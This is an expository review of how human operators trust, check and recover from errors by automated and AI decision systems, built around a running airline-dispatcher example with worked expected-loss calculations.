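# Trust and error recovery between human operators and machine decision-makers in real-time work

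## How people and machines share decisions while work is running

Pilots, nurses, control-room staff and programmers do much of their work with machines that propose decisions or carry them out. These machines range from simple alarms on patient monitors to AI agents, which are programs that plan and take many steps towards a goal on their own. Human factors, a field that draws on psychology and engineering to study how people work with technical systems, has dealt with such pairings since about 1950. An early method was to list what people and machines each do well, then give each task to whichever does it better. But Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. For example, someone who used to plan routes but now checks a machine's routes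 can fail in different ways.

The *operator* is the person who is responsible for the work while it runs and can accept, change or stop a machine's decision. The *machine decision-maker* is any system that proposes or carries out a decision.

Imagine an airline dispatcher, who plans routes from the ground and follows the flights once they are in the air. Storms have grown across the path of one of her aircraft. Her route-planning system proposes a diversion to the south, and the aircraft must turn within eight minutes to use it. She has a dozen other flights on her screens. (The captain and air traffic control also have a say, but the example is simpler without them.)

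### Who acts if the dispatcher does nothing

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people on the surface steer vehicles and mechanical arms on the sea bed with a computer's help. Their work introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which later authors have shortened and adapted many times, according to the history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Three arrangements are enough for the dispatcher, and she can tell them apart most quickly by asking what happens if she does nothing.

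Suppose first that the system only advises. The southern route appears on her screen, and the aircraft keeps flying towards the storm until she accepts it. She has to judge the proposal and act on it, so if she is busy elsewhere, a good diversion goes unused. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and defend software, calls this arrangement "in the loop". The machine prepares an action and executes it only after a person has approved that particular action.

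The same system could instead act unless stopped, sending the new route to the crew when a countdown ends. It would treat the operator's silence as consent, so she has to notice the countdown, find any reason to object, and object in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls this "on the loop" and would permit it only for reversible actions with limited consequences, with a person checking a sample of them afterwards.

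The system can also act first and then send her a message, for example that the flight has already turned south. She had no part in the decision, so she is left to judge whether the turn was a mistake and whether anyone can still correct it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a version in which the user can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch. It lists what should happen after someone presses the switch as an open question. For an aircraft in a storm, that question is most of the problem, because switching off the planner leaves the aircraft in the storm.

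Recent proposals choose among these arrangements by how easily someone can undo the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so human decisions should come at set points that depend on risk, reversibility and sensitivity. These design recommendations do not show that operators make good decisions at those points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a stricter standard than most: a person should count as oversight only if they are competent at the task and have the relevant information and enough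 time. By that standard, a dispatcher with an "accept" button and twenty seconds to use it would not count.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the machine will do the task well. *Reliance* is the operator's act of accepting the machine's decision or leaving the machine to act. The distinction comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which combines research on trust between people with research on trust in machines. They describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action (reliance) if circumstances allow.

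The dispatcher may trust the planner highly and still not rely on it. If sending its route to the crew takes four minutes of form-filling and she has two, she will read out a familiar route by radio instead. Lee and See give lack of time and too much effort as reasons operators leave trusted automation unused.

The dispatcher may also have good reason to rely on the planner when she has little trust in it. Suppose she thinks it is mediocre in storms, and worse than she is, but a passenger on another flight has collapsed and that crew needs an airport now. She accepts the planner's southern route because it looks tolerable and frees her for the emergency. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee in the United States, says that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person can be appropriate if it lets the person attend to something more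 important. Such cases make research harder to interpret because many studies, the committee noted, define or measure trust as reliance. A study of that kind would record this dispatcher as trusting a planner she thinks is poor.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Suppose the planner is right 95 times in 100 in settled weather and 70 times in 100 when storms grow quickly, and that one proposal in five concerns fast-growing storms. It is then right 90 times in 100 overall. A dispatcher who always expects 90 in 100 is well calibrated over the year but trusts the planner too much when storms grow quickly. The dispatcher's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means following the particular function in use and the conditions of the moment. They also separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust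 distinguishes a more capable machine from a less capable one. Someone whose trust barely changes between the two kinds of weather has poor resolution.

Lee and See sort the information that might help an operator match her trust to a machine's abilities into performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator who looks only at an automated planner's excellent record could miss that it is the wrong tool, for instance because its designers built it to save fuel on quiet days and its storm data arrive late.

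*Over-reliance* is accepting a machine decision that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of over-reliance. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

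A dispatcher whose trust is well calibrated can still make either mistake. Even if she knows that the planner is right 70 times in 100 tonight, she does not know whether this diversion is one of the 70. Knowing the planner's reliability helps her very little if they both tend to misjudge the same storms, according to research cited by the National Academies committee. Her decision should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

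### Slips and machine errors

A *slip* is an action that departs from a correct intention. For example, a dispatcher knows that an aircraft has 6.8 tonnes of fuel available for the rest of the flight. She means to type 6.8 but types 8.6.

The aircraft burns 2.4 tonnes of fuel an hour, so the southern route, which would take three hours and ten minutes, needs 7.6 tonnes. The planner calculates correctly but uses a wrong figure of 8.6 tonnes for the fuel on board, so it finds the route feasible with a tonne to spare. The aircraft actually has 6.8 tonnes, which is 0.8 tonnes less than it needs.

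A *machine error* is a machine output or action that is wrong for the situation, whatever its cause. The southern route is therefore a machine error, even though the planner worked exactly as its designers intended and the cause was a human slip. The broad definition suits the operator's position, because a wrong route on the screen looks the same to her whether it came from a typing slip, a software fault or old weather data. The cause matters a great deal for the cure, though. Auditing the planner's arithmetic would find nothing, and a full explanation of its reasoning would be correct from the first line to the last. Only a comparison with something outside the calculation, such as the fuel reading in the cockpit, will expose the problem. (If an out-of-date report had led her to believe that the figure was 8.6, typing it would have been no slip, since the action would have matched her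 intention.)

People who control something by hand often catch their own slips because they see the results within seconds, as when a pilot turns the wrong way and sees the horizon tilt. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators make the same types of error when setting up automatic equipment, but without adequate feedback. A dispatcher who types the wrong fuel figure, for example, still sees a feasible route. Bainbridge suggested building in feedback and basing automatic checks on the effects of an action, because checking the sequence of steps assumes that the operator works in one particular way.

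### What the clock adds

A dispatcher planning tomorrow's flights can set a doubtful route aside and check it later. Once the aircraft is in the air, checking a route uses up the time in which the aircraft can still take it. If a route is usable for less than nine minutes, a nine-minute check has the same effect as rejecting it, however accurate the check is.

Actions also stop being reversible. Once the aircraft passes the turning point, it can no longer take the southern route, and the fuel it has burned is gone. *Error recovery* means detecting an error, finding out what is wrong, and correcting it before harm is done. The *recovery window* is the time between the error and the point after which nobody can undo it. Even a detector that finds every error is of little use if it finds them after this window. If the dispatcher notices the fuel error half an hour after the turn, the aircraft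 may still be able to land somewhere short of its destination, but two hours later there may be no airport within reach.

Meanwhile, information keeps arriving. A new radar picture is due in four minutes and might settle the decision, but waiting for it would use half the time left. The proposal can also become outdated, since a route that was right on the radar picture from ten minutes ago can be wrong now even if the planner made no mistake. Other people have also begun to act on the old plan, so a revision that keeps more of it (one with greater *plan stability*) gives them less to redo.

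How much a person can contribute at such speed depends on the process. Bainbridge wrote that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds and without warning. If the process can wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. But it takes time to understand the current state of a process, and she noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must act at once has to rely on minimal information. Eight minutes is enough for the dispatcher if she has been following the flight, but not much time if she has to catch up first.

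### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Suppose a pilot flying ahead on the southern route reports severe turbulence, and the dispatcher reads the message but still accepts the diversion because the planner has marked it as safe. Researchers call this an error of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong suggestion. In an error of omission, the machine fails to warn of a problem and the operator, expecting a warning, does not look for it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* notes that earlier work has described inappropriate reliance as a form of automation bias. The two terms have different meanings, however. If the pilot's report had never reached the dispatcher, she would have over-relied on the planner without automation bias, because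 she would have had no contrary evidence. To measure automation bias, a researcher therefore has to show that contrary evidence was available to the operator, as well as count wrong acceptances.

Bainbridge explains why even a careful, well-motivated operator may end up in this position. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate. The remaining work is mostly monitoring, plus taking over when something goes wrong.

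Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge described experienced process operators who moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot the target and corrected. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may now be an inexperienced one. Operators are also likely to take over when conditions are abnormal and the work demands more skill than usual. The dispatcher's planner, for example, is likely to fail on a night of strange weather, and by then she may not have worked out a diversion herself for two years.

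Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, although the designers may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

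When automation moves operators into a watching role, they become worse at noticing failures and taking over after them. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The term is easily confused with "out of the loop" on autonomy scales, which describes a person's formal role. A dispatcher who approves every route by habit is formally in the loop but can still have the problem.

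*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies of process plants and flight decks, not on an experiment by Bainbridge. Some of the evidence she cites favors automation. People controlled a single simple process better by hand, but in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator, control was better with an autopilot. Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators, though she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This conclusion is in tension with the advice in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The advice is reasonable as far as the agent is concerned, but if Bainbridge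 is right, a long run of good performance also makes the person overseeing it a worse monitor. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her argument to her own discipline. It argues that human factors tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though its usual remedies of training, procedures and automation depend on people adapting them to each case.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

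The dispatcher's eight minutes raise three questions. How do operators decide whether to accept a machine's decision, and how should they? How does a team catch and correct machine errors and human slips within the recovery window? Why is changing a plan during execution a different problem from making one beforehand?

Theorists can work out what an ideal operator would do under stated assumptions, but this does not show that real operators come close to it. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, such as a drop in the machine's reliability, but usually with volunteers who have little to lose. Computer experiments compare methods of revising a plan over many cases, but leave out the people who have to follow it. Such studies can be far removed from real work. Writing about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a fellow researcher that models based on human information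 processing may fail to describe operators in complex systems, and urged the field to move from constrained artificial tasks towards the problems of real operating environments. Simulator studies are closer to real work because they put trained staff into realistic scenes, but the groups are often small and the staff always know that nobody will die. Records from deployed systems come from real work, but seldom show what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. Accident reports reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but leave out the days when the same crew and machine coped. Bainbridge also warned that error data of any kind can be unreliable, because people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

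## When an operator should accept a machine's decision

The dispatcher has eight minutes left and a southern route on her screen. She can accept the route now or spend some of that time checking it. A short calculation shows what that choice depends on.

### Accepting at once or checking first

If the planner's route is right with probability p, and acting on a wrong route causes a loss L, an operator who accepts the route at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L.

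A check costs c, which covers her effort, the delay to the aircraft and whatever she fails to notice on her other flights meanwhile. It catches a share s of the planner's errors, so she still acts on a wrong route with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). It also leads her to reject a share f of the right routes, and each of those rejections costs R. Assume that a caught error costs nothing more. Her expected loss from checking is then

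c + (1 − p)(1 − s)L + pfR

and checking beats accepting when

(1 − p)sL > c + pfR.

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the loss from doing the check plus the expected loss from rejecting good routes.

An operator should accept a planner's route without checking it when the probability p that the route is right exceeds (sL − c)/(sL + fR). Here L is the loss from accepting a wrong route, R is the loss from missing a right one, c is the cost of a check, s is the share of wrong routes that a check catches, and f is the share of right routes lost by checking. In this example, amounts are in thousands of dollars, with L = 100, R = 10, s = 0.6 and f = 0.02. On a quiet night a check costs 1, so the break-even value of p is 59/60.2, or about 0.98. On a busy night a check costs 3, and the break-even value falls to 57/60.2, or about 0.947. The operator should therefore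 check a planner that is right 95% of the time on the quiet night and accept its route on the busy one. The busy-night decision is close, because a check would prevent an expected loss of 3.00 and cost 3.19, including the expected loss from missing right routes. If a check takes longer than the route stays open, f is 1 because the operator loses every right route by checking.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler rule of this kind for software that reads financial documents. A person should review a field if its chance of being correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from an error. No single confidence threshold suits every field, because the losses and the reviewers differ. If reviewers are inaccurate or expensive enough,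 review is never worthwhile, however inaccurate the software is.

The share of errors caught also depends on how hard the operator looks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a formula with diminishing returns. With its other parameter set to 1, one unit of effort catches 67% of errors, two units catch 80% and four catch 89%. If avoiding a wrong route is worth 100 units of effort, the dispatcher should stop checking after about one unit when the planner is right 95% of the time, and after a little over three when it is right 70% of the time. This calculation ignores correct routes that the dispatcher rejects by mistake.

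All of this assumes that whoever bears the burden of checking also bears the loss. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) works through a medical example in which they are different people. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition has a 0.3 chance of being low severity, 0.6 of being medium and 0.1 of being high. Compared with no treatment, treatment is worth +1, −3 and +3 respectively. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. The decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the burden of investigating leaves 0.120.

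Now an AI system identifies the high-severity patients but provides no further information about the rest. Investigating the rest further is no longer worth the doctor's effort, so the doctor leaves them all untreated. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but the doctor's net result rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor spends no effort on investigation. If the patients bear the results of the decisions and the doctor bears the effort, the doctor is better off and the patients are worse off. For the same reason, a dispatcher who weighs her own effort against only her share of the loss would accept too many routes.

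### Rejecting without a check

The dispatcher can also reject the route without checking it and use an alternative she knows to be safe, such as sending the aircraft back. She loses R only if the planner was right, so her expected loss is pR. On the busy night, rejecting is best when p is below about 0.86, accepting is best when p is above 0.947, and checking is best in between.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for reasoning systems that have a weak check and a strong one that uses more resources. The best policy sets two thresholds on the weak check's score. It accepts above the upper threshold, rejects below the lower one, and runs the strong check in between. The dispatcher's choice follows the same pattern because each of her three expected losses is a straight line in p, and the line for checking is lowest only in the middle, if anywhere. If a check added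 a loss of 8, it would never be her best choice.

When a check can miss errors, higher stakes justify it only up to a point. On the quiet night, with p at 0.95, she should accept the route at once if the loss from a wrong route is below about 40, and check it if the loss is between there and about 415. Above 415 she should reject the route without checking, because her check misses two errors in five and the remaining risk is too great. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on stored information, derives this pattern in general form. It concludes that a system must be able to abstain directly, instead of only after it has used up its budget for checks. A perfect check stays worthwhile however high the stakes, provided that it costs less than pR, the expected loss from rejecting the route unseen.

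### The chance in this case

The planner's overall accuracy of 90% hides a difference between settled weather (95%) and the one proposal in five that concerns fast-growing storms (70%). These are the expected losses per proposal on a busy night, in thousands of dollars:

| Chance that the planner is right | Accept | Check | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (settled weather) | 5.00 | 5.19 | 9.50 |
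| 0.90 (overall) | 10.00 | 7.18 | 9.00 |
| 0.70 (fast-growing storms) | 30.00 | 15.14 | 7.00 |

A dispatcher who relies on the overall figure checks every proposal, but she should accept proposals in settled weather and reject them when storms are growing fast. Over 100 proposals, checking every one costs 718, while using the right figure for each kind of weather costs 540.

She also has to know what p is the probability of. If a route has 20 legs and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole route has only about an 82% chance of being right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* makes the same point about text, noting that well-calibrated scores for each fragment don't automatically give a calibrated probability for the whole document.

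Overall accuracy is most misleading when the event is rare. Suppose one fuel entry in 1,000 contains a dangerous slip, and an alarm sounds for 99% of the dangerous entries and 1% of the correct ones. Among 100,000 entries, 100 are dangerous and set off 99 alarms. The other 99,900 are correct and set off 999 alarms. So only 99 of 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true. The alarm classifies 99% of entries correctly, but an alarm that never sounded would classify 99.9% correctly.

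Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake. If a slip causes a loss of 100 units, each ignored alarm carries an expected loss of 9. A check that uses 1 unit and finds 60% of the slips would prevent 5.4 units of that loss. When the alarm is silent, only about one entry in 99,000 is dangerous, so a check wastes time. Experiments are needed to show whether operators keep checking after ten false alarms for every true one.

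### Trust as a guide to reliance

Dispatchers don't calculate p precisely when a storm is approaching. Lee and See argue that trust instead guides people's reliance on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. In the accept-or-check rule, trust roughly takes the place of p, while workload and the effort of using the machine affect the decision through c.

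In their model, good trust has calibration, resolution and specificity, and lacking each one leads to a different mistake about p. An operator with poor calibration either estimates p too high and accepts decisions she should have checked, or estimates it too low and checks or rejects too many. With poor resolution, a dispatcher's estimate might fall only from 0.905 in settled weather to 0.88 in fast-growing storms. Her estimate is right on average, but she will check everything on the busy night. If her trust lacks specificity, she may extend her confidence in the planner's fuel arithmetic to its storm forecasts, or leave p unchanged when the radar feed stalls.

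A wrong probability does damage only if it leads to a different action from the true one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probabilities from several sources, uses a standard model in which only the ratio of review cost to prevented loss matters. An operator who believes 0.99 when the truth is 0.985 loses nothing on the quiet night, because both figures are above the break-even. But the break-even moves during a shift as she gets busier or the stakes change, so a biased estimate that happens to suit tonight's costs may fail tomorrow. The true probability gives the lowest avoidable expense at every ratio, which is the best argument for calibrated trust as a goal.

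Lee and See's account also suggests why trust can go wrong even when the record is available. People form trust partly by analysis, but also by analogy and feeling, and reputation and gossip shape it before they have used the machine. Trust tends to be more volatile when it rests on a single basis, such as a run of good results, than when it has several. Making people more suspicious may not help. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Their model gives no formula for how far trust should fall after a failure.

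### Combining judgements and delegating them

Instead of leaving the operator to accept or reject the machine's decision as a whole, software could combine her judgement with the machine's, or send each case to whichever of them is more likely to be right. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask how well calibrated the operator and the machine must each be for either arrangement to work.

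Calibration can be defined relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. Suppose a dispatcher sorts storms into "growing" and "fading" and assigns the right probability to each group. She is calibrated for that grouping even if she cannot tell one growing storm from another, but calibration for a finer grouping would reflect more knowledge.

Software that combines the two judgements receives the machine's full set of probabilities but only a single answer from the person, such as "go south". That answer does not show whether she has recognised a type of storm that she nearly always judges correctly or is close to guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even the best combining rule preserves the machine's calibration but not the person's. In their simulation, the average gap between stated and actual probabilities was zero across the machine's groups.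 Across the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the two saw related information and 0.14 when they saw independent information. Asking the person several times would recover some of what a single answer leaves out, as would calibrating the machine to the person's groups as well as its own.

Delegation avoids this loss because either the person or the machine makes each prediction alone. The difficulty is then in choosing between them, because the component that chooses must identify the cases where the person is better. The more detailed her expertise is, the more of it this component has to reproduce, and eventually the component might make her unnecessary.

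Software that assigns each case to either the dispatcher or the planner cannot choose perfectly if the dispatcher has information that the software cannot observe. Suppose the planner is right about a certain kind of storm 80% of the time. The dispatcher is right 95% of the time when she has just spoken to a pilot ahead and 60% of the time when she has not, and she has spoken to one in half the cases. Her average is 77.5%, so software that cannot detect her radio calls will send every case to the planner and be right 80% of the time. If it could detect them, it would send her the cases in which she had spoken to a pilot and be right 87.5% of the time. This is why Nalisnick and colleagues consider it more natural to combine the two judgments when the person has much private information.

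The paper's proofs assume that both parties are already calibrated, which is hard to verify and often false of people. This matters less than it might, because most of the results describe failures that occur even when both parties are calibrated. The paper does not test its delegation results on human decisions, and it leaves out how people and machines adapt to each other over time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

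One established way to combine a machine's judgement with a person's is to multiply the machine's odds by odds based on the person's past accuracy. This assumes that the two judgements are independent given the right answer. Suppose both favour the southern route at 4 to 1, or 80%. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If they both read the same radar picture, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

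Nalisnick and colleagues show that this method worsens a machine's probabilities even when the machine already makes the best possible use of the shared information. They also tested it on 28,997 image classifications by 145 people, varying the calibration of the image classifier. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictor.

An operator can mistakenly count the same evidence twice, and this can reverse her decision. Suppose a dispatcher has radar data that favours the southern route at 3 to 1 and a pilot's report that counts against it at 4 to 1. Together they make the odds 4 to 3 against. The planner, which uses only the radar data, then recommends going south. If the dispatcher treats this recommendation as fresh evidence at 3 to 1, she counts the radar twice and her odds become 9 to 4 in favour.

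Researchers call this *correlation neglect*. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who adds her own evidence to the AI's and decides by the sign of the total. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence as a fraction of its undiscounted weight. A worker who accounts for overlap correctly and has β = 1 is never less accurate with the AI than without it.

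In the model, an AI can make a worker less accurate if she ignores the overlap between its evidence and her own. This happens when the overlap, λ, is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is her trust in the AI, and the AI's evidence is less than (β + 2λ − 2)/β times as informative as hers. With full trust and 90% overlap, this threshold is 0.8. With the same overlap and trust of only 0.5, it falls to 0.6. Lower trust therefore protects her, because she gives less weight to evidence she is counting twice.

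Full trust is not always best for a worker who double-counts, which complicates the case for calibration. But low trust wastes the advice of a strong AI, so the AI alone starts to outperform the team sooner. Kong and colleagues suggest training machines to supply what the person lacks, which helps even if the machine becomes no more accurate.

The model was estimated from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part used for the estimate, workers first answered alone and then saw the response of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with help, yet the workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the weight they should have given it under the estimated model.

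With GPT-4o, the human-AI teams were right 85.1% of the time and the AI alone 88.4%. Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that picked the likelier answer whenever the worker and the AI disagreed, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

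GPT-4o is an old model, released in 2024, so these percentages don't show the gap between people and current systems. The workers were also answering quiz questions, not controlling anything in real time. Some of what the researchers count as undertrust may be workers not knowing how accurate the AI was on each question, because the researchers measured that accuracy from up to 50 of the AI's answers, which no worker could see. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap entirely, but they show little else about double-counting because the estimated overlap was small (7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama).

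### Objections to calibration as a goal

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee doubt that giving operators better information about a machine will be enough. (This is Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of Lee and See.) They argue that calibration researchers usually assume one person is supervising a capable machine, and measure how well she tells its good outputs from its bad ones. People doing complex work often face a hard choice whatever information they have, and too much information can tire them until they hand the decision to the machine. Chiou and Lee would rather make the machine *responsive*, meaning able to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as situations change. A responsive flight-planning system would point out a turbulence report that the dispatcher had missed, or hold back a minor proposal while she dealt with an emergency. The National Academies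 committee also favoured responsiveness, and cited conflicting results on whether calibrated trust is enough to improve performance.

The best reply is that responsiveness mostly helps by improving the conditions under which she makes the same choice. A planner that warns her about its old radar data gives her a better estimate of p. Good timing lowers c, and a reminder about the missed report raises s. But she still has to decide whether to accept the route, and now she must also judge how often the planner fails to point out what she has missed. If it catches nine missed reports in ten and she believes it catches all of them, she is again relying on it too much.

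Calibration becomes more important under one of Chiou and Lee's own criteria, that the machine should put shared goals first even when these conflict with the goals of the person working with it. If a planner overrides the dispatcher's preference to protect the airline's schedule, she needs to know how reliably it identifies the airline's goals, because she is responsible for the flight. There is also little evidence yet that responsive machines do better. Chiou and Lee knew of no instrument for measuring responsiveness, and their five criteria, drawn from a list of 15 items compiled by their own team, had not yet been tested with human participants. Their argument is still sound advice for designers, since it may well be easier to make a planner report the age of its data than to train every dispatcher to guess it.

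Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The recommendation was correct about the distance and the hiker trusted it, but neither fact settles whether the decision was good.

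Benk and Sokol argue that calibration requires fixed goals, a complete list of options and someone who can say what the correct output was. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call *small worlds*, where the possible states and consequences are known. In *large worlds*, people may not know all their options, and their goals may change while they decide, sometimes because of the AI. Trusting a tool is then only one of several strategies. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Even a better formal theory of reliance, they argue, would work only once somebody had settled what the decision was about.

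Existing ideas about trust can explain some of the hiker's trouble. Lee and See include a machine's purpose among the grounds for trusting it, and a tool built to find short paths gives no reason to expect a sheltered one. A hiker with suitably specific trust would have relied on the tool for distance but not for safety. Much of the dispatcher's work is also close to a small world. The question of whether 6.8 tonnes of fuel will cover a route that needs 7.6 has a correct answer, and turning back is already one of her options. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for problems like this but object to using it as a general-purpose standard.

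That narrower point is right, and it applies to dispatchers too. Suppose a passenger collapses on the flight approaching the storm. One route reaches a small airport soonest, while another takes longer but ends near a large hospital. Until the dispatcher and the captain decide whether landing sooner or landing near the hospital matters more, no route is "right" and p has no value to estimate.

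## How errors are detected, explained and corrected

An operator who follows the accept-or-check rule perfectly will still accept some wrong decisions. On a busy night in settled weather, the dispatcher should take the planner's routes unchecked, even though one in twenty is wrong. Whether a wrong route does harm depends on what happens next. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) reviews research on how people deal with automation errors and divides the work into detecting an error, understanding it and correcting it. It covers automation that does the wrong thing as well as automation that stops working, as on Eastern Air Lines flight 401, where the crew did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding the aircraft's altitude.

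### From noticing to correcting

The planner can produce a wrong route because the dispatcher typed 8.6 tonnes of fuel instead of 6.8. It can also produce one when the fuel figure is right, if it is using a radar picture that is 25 minutes old and the route crosses a storm that has grown since then.

Someone can detect either error just by noticing that two pieces of information disagree. The captain sees 6.8 tonnes on the fuel gauge but 8.6 on the flight plan, or a pilot ahead reports turbulence where the planner's map shows clear air. The cause may still be unclear. A gap of 1.8 tonnes could come from a typing slip, a fuel leak or a faulty gauge. The turbulence could mean that the radar data are old, or that radar does not show this kind of rough air.

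Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, use *fault* for whatever puts a system into a wrong state, *error* for the wrong state itself, and *failure* for the faulty behaviour that can follow. In the fuel slip, the dispatcher's keystrokes are the fault, the stored figure of 8.6 is the error, and the impossible route is the failure. The operator usually sees the failure first and has to work backwards to explain the error, but different faults can produce the same failure. Research that Honig and Oron-Gilad cite suggests that even trained roboticists often cannot tell what caused the symptoms they see.

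What the dispatcher can correct depends on how far back she traces the error. If she only rejects the southern route and asks for another, the planner will calculate from the same incorrect figure of 8.6 tonnes and may offer a route that needs 7.9. Correcting the stored figure fixes every later route but does not bring back an aircraft that has already turned, so she may have to correct the figure and also request a new route.

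Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a classification of robot errors that calls an error *socially recoverable* if a little help is enough to save the original plan. The southern route is short by 0.8 tonnes of fuel, or 20 minutes of flying, so it would work if air traffic control gave the flight a shortcut that saved more than 20 minutes. Without one, the dispatcher needs a different plan.

### What affects each stage

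McBride and colleagues sort the variables that influence recovery into four groups: those of the machine, those of the person, those of the task, and *emergent* variables, which arise when the other three combine. Workload is emergent, for example, because it depends on both what the task demands and what the person can manage. The framework that joins the groups is a proposal, and McBride and colleagues considered the recovery process poorly understood. Some of the individual links have much better evidence than others.

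There is good evidence that operators detect fewer of a machine's errors when other tasks compete for their attention. *Complacency*, in this research, means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also describes an "automation conundrum", in which a more reliable machine makes its supervisor a worse monitor. This generalisation draws on several lines of research but does not specify how much detection declines for a given gain in reliability.

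On correcting errors, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. As automation did more of the task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people did worse when they had to take over. They also became less aware of the situation, and researchers theorise that this is why takeovers go badly. The evidence that awareness and takeover performance both decline is stronger than the evidence that one causes the other.

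Knowledge of the machine also seems to help. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (2014), crews dealing with a fuel-system failure performed better if they knew the system and trusted it appropriately. Their overall performance does not show whether this knowledge helped them explain the failure or just notice it sooner.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a louder alarm may alert a busy dispatcher to a problem without helping her identify it.

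### How slips come to light

*Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) distinguishes several ways people discover their own slips. They may notice the action itself, as when a dispatcher feels her fingers hit the keys in the wrong order. They may notice that the outcome looks wrong, as when the planner offers a route she knows is too long for the fuel on board. Or a constraint may stop them, as when a form rejects the entry. *Human Error* (Reason, 1990) also discusses detection by other people, such as a captain who reads the figure she entered and questions it.

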